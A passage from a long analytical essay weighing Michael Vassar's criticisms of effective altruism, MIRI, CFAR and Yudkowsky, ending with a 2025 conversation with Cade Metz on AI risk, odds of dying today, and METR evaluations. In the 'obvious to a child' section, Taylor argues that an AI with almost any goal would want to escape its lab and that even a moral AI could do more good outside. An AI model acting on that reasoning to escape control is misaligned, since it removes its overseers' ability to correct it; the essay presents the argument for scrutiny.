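In a later instalment of the memoir, Davis describes a 2019 phone call in which Vassar compared EA to the Catholic Church. Vassar called the Pope fraudulent because the office claims power and money on the basis of a direct relationship with God that doesn't exist, and the Pope must know this on some level. Similarly, Vassar said, GiveWell's authority rested on the pretence that it made decisions based on numbers, and its staff must have known on some level that it didn't.

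The phrase "on some level" turns a charge of bias into a charge of fraud without any evidence of what the staff believed. Hoffman defended this use of words by asking what a scam is, if not systematically misinforming people about what you offer in a way that moves resources towards you. Davis replied that intent sometimes matters, since the law treats a driver who accidentally kills a pedestrian differently from a murderer. Scott Alexander also objected to calling people liars when their motives had led them astray but they weren't consciously lying. Alexander and Davis were right. If "fraud" covers every error that brings in money, a donor can't tell from the word whether to ask for better statistics or take legal action.

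Davis thinks the collapse of FTX makes Hoffman's early warnings look prescient. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that effective altruists had founded to earn money for donations, turned out in 2022 to be an enormous fraud. The fraud is good evidence that the movement could badly misjudge one of its own successes, but it isn't evidence about GiveWell's estimates.

The clearest concession in the 2021 discussion was about the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's main organisations, and Leverage Research, a group that had worked with it and later had a very bad reputation. CEA had sponsored the Pareto Fellowship, a programme for promising students and people early in their careers. Participants reported that Leverage had largely run the fellowship, but CEA wrote in its public list of its own mistakes that two CEA staff had run it, without mentioning Leverage. One person in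 the discussion agreed that CEA had misrepresented its history with Leverage and had sometimes lied to avoid mentioning it, and thought that this was bad and still going on.

Others disagreed about the motive. One suggested that CEA might have suspected Leverage of being dangerous without evidence it could share, and so avoided giving the group credit that would sound like an endorsement. The participant who had made the concession thought this was partly right, but said CEA also worried about its own image and was willing to stretch the truth to protect it. Participants also disputed whether CEA had used legal threats to cover things up. One pointed out that two parties can agree to keep quiet just because they want a quarrel to end, and accounts differed on whether CEA and Leverage had any agreement.

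This is the only charge against EA in the discussion where someone sympathetic to the other side said that people had lied. It also supports Vassar's point about principles, because a rule of honesty is supposed to prevent people from hiding awkward facts for the good of the movement. But the charge concerns how CEA described its past, and it doesn't show that the charities EA recommends are ineffective.

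### MIRI, CFAR and their leaders

One commenter understood that Vassar accepted the danger from AI but doubted the value of MIRI and CFAR's work. Another added that working on AI risk doesn't necessarily reduce it. OpenAI employed people who believed they were making AI safe, while outsiders openly debated whether they were making things worse. People who think they are good because they do this work will find that question hard to ask.

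Taylor's post provides some of the evidence from inside MIRI that Vassar's theory lacked. According to *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, MIRI became very secretive around 2017. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, and instead to go through an executive who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor was discouraged from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing it openly could bring AI sooner. Jack Gallagher, who was also at MIRI, later complained that respected colleagues had decided the world would end very soon and made it extremely difficult to check their work.

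A moral maze depends on this kind of executive control over who learns what. But someone who sincerely thought that a careless remark could help to build a dangerous machine would make the same rules. The secrecy doesn't show that MIRI was wrong or dishonest, but it made it hard for even MIRI's own researchers to find out whether it was.

Hoffman's example of misleading conduct was a public statement by Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, that he was "excited" to see OpenAI enter the field. Soares explained privately that he hadn't necessarily meant this in a positive way, and that "terrified" would have been closer to what he meant. Davis expected most adults to dismiss this as normal press-release language. The statement still gave Soares plausible deniability, because a reader would have taken it as a welcome, yet he could truthfully say that he never called OpenAI a good idea.

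Vassar's harshest reported remarks were about Yudkowsky and came out of a dispute over words. In November 2018, while discussing transgender people's pronouns on Twitter, Yudkowsky wrote that insisting on one meaning of a disputed word isn't standing in defence of truth. Davis thought this contradicted Yudkowsky's own essays, which taught that a definition can be wrong if it groups unlike things together. Davis, Vassar and several friends, including Hoffman and later Taylor, wrote to Yudkowsky repeatedly to ask for a public correction. When they didn't get the engagement they wanted, Vassar said they should all be clear among themselves that Yudkowsky was "choosing to be a cult leader". Vassar thought the dispute mattered beyond pronouns because the name "rationalism" would go on attracting and misleading people.

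Davis treats private correspondence as confidential and doesn't say whether Yudkowsky answered the emails. In public, Yudkowsky soon wrote that Davis's position was "not ontologically confused". In the summer of 2019 the journalist Kelsey Piper, who knew several of the people involved, told Davis that Yudkowsky would predictably not make a public statement, because in his experience hostile readers took such statements out of context and used them against MIRI. In September 2020 Yudkowsky published a clarification that Davis accepted as settling the main point. A delay of almost two years is poor behaviour for somebody who teaches people to correct their errors, but it is a weak basis for calling him a cult leader, since cult leaders don't usually concede the point.

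Vassar also told Davis to regard Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, CFAR's president, as enemy combatants. Davis says Vassar meant that, like soldiers on the other side of a war, they weren't especially to blame, because the power they served directed their actions. He also meant that one should plan for a generous peace afterwards. This view fits the theory of moral mazes better than the charge of fraud does.

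Salamon had already publicly criticised Vassar in February 2019, before he said this, to undo the effect of her earlier endorsements of him. Taylor recalls an earlier complaint by Salamon that Vassar was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". At the time, Taylor took this to mean that the community needed to agree on its leaders in order to act together, which seemed "culty" to her. Years later, Salamon explained that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was lowering people's opinions selectively and not raising any. Her explanation is reasonable, but there is no record of the conversation to settle what she meant.

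The charges against CFAR are much vaguer. Taylor considered it "pretty corrupt" at the time, and Vassar reportedly thought the same, but neither is on record with a detailed criticism of what its workshops taught. Oliver Habryka, who revived LessWrong in 2017, remembers a slogan on CFAR's website about pursuing rationality for its own sake for the sake of existential risk. He found it funny, and it does suggest two aims that might conflict. A teacher who also recruits for AI safety would prefer that students reach one conclusion, even though teaching them to reason well means accepting whatever they conclude.

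Salamon came close to admitting a trade-off in her answer to Davis. When Davis complained in 2019 that the community had abandoned its promise of unrestricted truth-seeking, she replied that this had never really been part of the original vision. She agreed that someone could have got that idea from Yudkowsky's early essays, but said that other essays from the same time had warned against politics, so it wasn't surprising that people avoided controversy. That July, Davis, Hoffman and Taylor met most of the LessWrong team. Taylor came away thinking everyone agreed that newcomers should somehow be warned that the site no longer tried to think clearly about everything. Its leaders were willing to give up some controversial subjects to stay respectable and concentrate on AI.

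Davis argued that this bargain can't work, and compared it to building a calculator that never displays the number 13. That calculator fails on 6 + 7, but also on (6 + 7) + 1, because 13 comes up along the way, and on endless other sums. Steven Kaas, another long-standing member of the community, defended giving some things up. He said that gravity hinders NASA far more than it hinders a software company, but NASA still shouldn't spend any effort on reducing it. Whether LessWrong's bargain was good depends on how often the avoided subjects come up in reasoning about AI. Pronouns probably don't come up very often, but the honesty of AI companies and of the people who fund safety research does, and a community that learned to keep quiet about that would reach wrong conclusions about AI, the subject it cared about most.

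## What Vassar said about the AI safety movement in 2025, and how it has held up

On 2 October 2025 Vassar and Zack Davis met Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, to talk about the book Metz was writing on the rationalists. Jessica Taylor joined partway through. They had a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's new book on the table, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Davis published a transcript, so we no longer have to rely on other people's memories for Vassar's views on the movement. Metz's book may not be out yet, since SV Authors Fest's 2026 profile, *Cade Metz*, lists only his earlier book, *Genius Makers*.

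### A danger "obvious to a child"

Vassar still thought the danger from AI was real. He told Metz that anyone who pursues truth even casually will conclude that AI would destroy the world, and that thinking harder will make them more certain. He pointed to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, *Frankenstein* and the Czech play that introduced the word "robot" as signs that people have always known this. When Metz asked him to explain the conclusion to somebody without any context, he refused, because he thinks nobody can explain why a thing is obvious before you think it through. He conceded that obvious things can be false, but he was puzzled that everyone acts as if this one were false and nobody says why.

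Old stories are good evidence of what people fear, but not of how machines will behave. Davis had made nearly the same point in an email to Metz that August, arguing that the right concepts for a new phenomenon won't much resemble humanity's past fears and fantasies. Taylor gave the argument that Vassar wouldn't, using the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI escapes from its creator. She pointed out that an AI with almost any goal would want to get out of the lab, and that even a perfectly moral AI could do more good outside. A sceptic can examine this argument, for instance by asking whether real AI systems have goals of that kind. Taylor thought people should study that question in existing language models instead of assuming the answer. Vassar said he wasn't applying the argument to today's machines, although Yudkowsky was.

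### The falling brick

Metz replied that a brick could fall on his head when he left home, and asked how likely AI was to kill him that same day. Vassar said it was far likelier than the brick. Metz then suggested a car accident as the comparison, and Taylor made a rough estimate. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive within 100 years and is equally likely to arrive on any day. A century has about 36,500 days, so

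$$P(\text{AI kills you today}) = \frac{1}{36{,}500} \times P(\text{it kills you, if it arrives}).$$

Vassar rounded the first factor to 36,000 to 1. If superintelligence had an even chance of killing everyone, the risk for today would be about 1 in 73,000.

Vassar said the risk from the car was much lower, and on these assumptions he was right. Roughly 40,000 of 340 million Americans die on the road each year, or about 1 in 3 million per day. AI is then the greater danger today if superintelligence has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of killing you when it arrives.

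Metz objected that a brick exists, while this AI may or may not. Davis and Vassar answered that the brick that falls just as Metz walks out is hypothetical too. This is a good answer, because people give probabilities to rain and football results without first having to show that the storm or the winning goal exists.

Metz's much stronger objection was that he had asked about today, and Taylor had spread the risk over a century. Her result depends on today being as likely as any other day, which she said was "not exactly right". If building superintelligence will take at least ten more years, the risk today is practically zero, even though the risk over the century may be just as high. Vassar replied that an AI that killed you today would be one that nobody at the table knew about. Davis imagined a secret lab, and thought it pretty improbable. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that hidden work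 has gone far enough for Taylor's even spread to apply, and today is otherwise safe, then today's risk falls to about 1 in 3.65 million. That is slightly below the risk from the car, even if superintelligence always kills.

Vassar also said that the probability was "essentially certainty" and that the book's title said so. The title is about what happens if somebody builds the machine. An estimate for today also needs the chance that somebody has already built it, which is what Metz was asking about. This doesn't make the danger over a lifetime small, and Davis and Vassar would have done better to discuss that danger from the start.

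### Fame and respectability

Vassar began his criticism of the movement by comparing Yudkowsky's reputation with that of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Kurzweil had made predictions that sounded ridiculous and, in Vassar's view, came true. Yudkowsky's reputation had risen much faster without a similar record. Vassar speculated that "the beta on doomerism is greater than the alpha on correct prediction". In finance, beta measures how far an investment moves with the market, and alpha is the extra return that comes from skill. He meant that Yudkowsky had mostly gained from a growing demand for apocalyptic warnings.

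Vassar didn't list Kurzweil's predictions or score them against Yudkowsky's. Taylor mentioned one of Yudkowsky's predictions that had failed. Yudkowsky had expected AI to move quickly past the range between a village idiot and Einstein, Taylor said, but had recently admitted that it was staying around human level for a while. Scoring Yudkowsky's predictions is also a problem because, if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be alive to give credit for it.

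Davis's August email has another explanation. Silicon Valley people already spoke the language of science, and they found Yudkowsky's essays on evidence and probability credible in a way that Kurzweil's visions of immortality were not. The two explanations probably apply to different periods. Yudkowsky had a devoted following by 2008, when hardly anyone wanted to hear about AI risk, so his essays are the better explanation for that following. Demand for warnings may well explain the advertisement for his book beside a San Francisco highway in 2025.

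Vassar thought this advertisement was the real news about the book. He said that if anybody were thinking, nobody would build such a machine or need a book telling them not to. When Metz asked why the community had stopped thinking, Vassar said, "They got respectable and it turned out thinking wasn't respectable."

The first claim is too strong, because someone can think clearly about the danger and still build AI in the belief that a rival will do it anyway. There is some support for the second. A person who joined the Centre for Effective Altruism in about 2015 remembers Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, advising him the year before that people should stop building the rationality community and build EA instead. Muehlhauser's reason, as he remembers it, was that EA was less embarrassing and would gain more traction with powerful people. This is one person's memory, but it describes exactly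 the choice Vassar complained about. The new book is evidence against the second claim, because people who care mainly about looking respectable are unlikely to tell the public that everyone will die.

Benjamin Hoffman had made a similar complaint that July, in a form that others could check. LessWrong's moderators were considering banning Said Achmiz, a commenter known for demanding rigour and giving offence. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025), Hoffman calls the ban stupid but is much more concerned with three occasions when a proper rationality community would have stopped everything to find out what had gone wrong. One was the dispute over words that Davis had documented. Another was Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022. Hoffman took that post, together with what had become of OpenAI, to show that the movement's political strategy had failed. The third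 was that people in EA kept repeating naive cost-effectiveness figures.

The replies don't fit the claim that nobody was thinking. One reader said "Death with Dignity" had made them give up on MIRI having a plan and take responsibility for the problem themselves. Another remembered CFAR holding a postmortem with lots of in-person discussion, but didn't recall a write-up. Someone else thought MIRI had been much more willing to play along with AI companies and effective altruists before 2022, and had since become openly critical. Hoffman answered that a change of attitude is not enough without investigating why the old one had seemed sensible.

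Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with Hoffman about the dispute over words and about EA. He said he had spent many hundreds of hours on postmortems or on calling for them, and pointed to his essay on why effective altruists and rationalists sometimes go crazy. Hoffman replied that the essay explained deviance when the problem was corruption, and that it was dishonest to keep discussing the problem without engaging with his own existing explanations. That accusation was unfair, because Habryka had read those explanations and found them useful but didn't think they settled the matter. Still, a postmortem that stays in private conversations and scattered comments doesn't help the next group avoid the same mistakes. Hoffman's narrower charge, that the community failed to learn in public, holds up against the replies much better than Vassar's does.

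### "Doomsday cult" and "propaganda"

Davis and Taylor gave the harshest descriptions of the movement in the October conversation. Davis said that Vassar had set out in 2009 to make people saner and better at reasoning, but that the result was a "doomsday cult", and added that doomsday was still real. Davis also called the book propaganda for the public and policymakers. Taylor agreed about its third part but considered the first closer to popular science. She thought that the authors warned readers at length against false hope in technical solutions and then offered them hope in political ones.

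Both were worried about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Davis feared that if language models were not the superintelligence Yudkowsky had warned about, the movement would deserve to lose credibility, and people might then ignore a real danger five or fifteen years later. This risk is a practical consequence of the market Vassar described, because rewarding alarming warnings also means rewarding early ones.

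Metz asked Vassar why the community had become a doomsday cult, and Vassar protested. He thought Metz already knew the answer and wanted someone else to give a false one. He applied the word "cult" to the establishment, including the New York Times, and denied that rationalists were behaving like a cult when they refused to speak to Metz. Vassar was more protective of the community here than in the 2018 remarks about Yudkowsky that Davis had reported.

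### Objectivity and the label "post-rationalist"

In 2021 Vassar told Greenberg that most people use words for their effect rather than to describe the world. In 2025 he put most of the blame on elites, saying that in 2008 the people in power "gave lip service to truth" and that now they openly despised it. The rationalists, in his account, had taken everyone at their word and assumed that people were trying to be objective but doing it badly, so it made sense to teach them how and to explain what was at stake. He said that once you discover people aren't trying, you look for those who still are.

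He expected to find them among ordinary people. He said he and Yudkowsky had noticed that cab drivers and people in shops had a strong intuition that humanity shouldn't make itself extinct, while elites tended to call extinction the cycle of life. This is hard to reconcile with his claim to Greenberg that regular people never think, or with his remark to Metz, minutes earlier, that people in general weren't thinking either.

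Vassar's main example was the New York Times. He wanted chatbots to act as a neutral third party, so that nobody in a discussion could pretend not to know what everyone knows, and he asked Claude to explain how the paper's worldview had changed since 2008. Claude answered at length that the paper had moved from traditional objectivity to an openly progressive outlook, and Vassar was delighted that it had needed no prompting. But he had already assumed in his question that the worldview had changed. He should at least have asked Claude whether it had, or asked for the best case that it hadn't.

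Davis had better evidence, a 2022 remark by the journalist Matt Yglesias that the paper had decided to cover technology companies as a power centre that needed humbling. Metz replied that Yglesias wasn't there and that editors have always had to choose what to cover. Vassar agreed that they have. He defined objectivity as comparing pieces of evidence to find out whether a claim was true and, if it wasn't, whether the person making it was lying or had made a reasonable mistake, which never required infinite attention.

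This is a good definition, but Vassar doesn't follow it. When he accused GiveWell of fraud, he ignored the difference between a lie and an error. He did so again with Metz, saying that people who argue that truth doesn't exist are obviously lying. Before the conversation ended, Metz, a reporter at the paper in question, said that he believed in truth and objectivity. Vassar might call this lip service, but even that would contradict his claim that lip service to truth had disappeared.

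His complaint about Metz's manner was fairer. Metz kept saying "got it" when he plainly hadn't, and Vassar described modern politeness as roughly the opposite of active listening, because people avoid committing to having understood anything. Similarly, in an interview in August 2020, Metz promised that the Times would get its story about Slate Star Codex right, but when Vassar asked what that would mean, Metz never told him.

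All this makes "post-rationalist" a poor label for Vassar. *A Short History of Postrationality*, a talk by the person who brought the word into the original group, traces the scene to a house party and a reading circle in Berkeley around 2014 and 2015. Its members had friends who had taken CFAR's workshops and still weren't achieving their goals. They decided that reasoning had to be integrated with the body and daily life, and read books on tennis, improvised theatre and adult development. The speaker thinks the typical rationalist is secretly a logical positivist, someone who hopes to describe the whole world from first principles.

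Vassar was also disappointed with CFAR, but for almost the opposite reason. He told Metz that rationality and objectivity are "obvious synonyms", and he complains that the rationalists gave them up. He recommends postmodernist texts as a guide to how powerful people behave, though he thinks the texts' outlook is insane. He is a post-rationalist only in the sense that he left the community and now attacks it.

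### Who created effective altruism

When Metz asked why the rationalists had dovetailed with EA, Vassar said, "We created the EA community." He argued that EA is just the idea that people should be rational about philanthropy, which follows directly from the rationalists' outlook. But holding that idea doesn't show that the rationalists created EA, since anyone who compares charities carefully holds it too.

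The usual history of effective altruism starts in February 2012, when Toby Ord, Will MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched CEA. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a fierce critic of the movement, gives that date in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. CEA included Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell in 2007 after working at a hedge fund.

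Vassar answered that Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, which he said had always been concerned mainly with AI risk. But he also told Metz that the institute predated the rationalists, and that Yudkowsky was saying little that Bostrom hadn't said three or four years earlier. On that account, Bostrom's circle influenced both movements, and the rationalists didn't create EA.

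The rationalists did supply EA with people and a cause. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman were prominent at MIRI before they became prominent effective altruists, so rationalists who blame EA for its record on AI are partly blaming their own colleagues. Another replied that the two had thought quite differently from Yudkowsky for more than a decade. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were then often convinced by the arguments about existential risk, which Yudkowsky had done a great deal to spread. It is fair to say that the rationalists helped to shape EA. If Vassar's stronger claim were true, the faults he finds in EA would be partly the fault of MIRI under his own presidency.

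Metz also wondered why so many people deny belonging to EA. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was by Metz's count about the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and now says he isn't an effective altruist. Vassar attributed this to plausible deniability, which he considers a habit of the whole left, including EA. He may be right, but Amodei could also have changed his mind, or never thought that pledging to give money away made him part of a movement. Honest people also had good reason to avoid the name after FTX collapsed.

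The old forum posts that Techdirt reproduces are much better evidence for Vassar. In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk could not be the public face of EA, and that only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognisable as good. Scott Alexander wrote the same year that even supporters of AI risk charities like himself should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Weiss-Blatt goes too far in concluding that the founders planned from the first day to mislead donors, since they discussed all this on forums that anyone could read, and money given for mosquito nets still bought mosquito nets. But leading rationalists and effective altruists did choose what to emphasise by its effect on recruits, and Vassar objects to exactly this use of words.

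### A forecast about METR

Vassar rarely makes claims that events can test, but Davis's August 2025 email reports one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Davis recalled Vassar saying that this work was probably bogus, because if it measured what it was supposed to, there would be more impressive commercial uses of AI agents. Davis wasn't certain of the wording, but sent Vassar a copy of the email.

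This was a weak reason to doubt METR in mid-2025. Companies need time to turn a new ability into products, so a model could already complete long tasks in a test while few businesses had worked out how to use it.

Commercial success wouldn't show that METR's measure is accurate either, since customers may pay a lot for help with short tasks. A better test would be whether models that do well on METR's longer tasks also finish longer jobs inside companies. Vassar still deserves some credit for making an argument that evidence could prove wrong, which he hadn't done with preference falsification.
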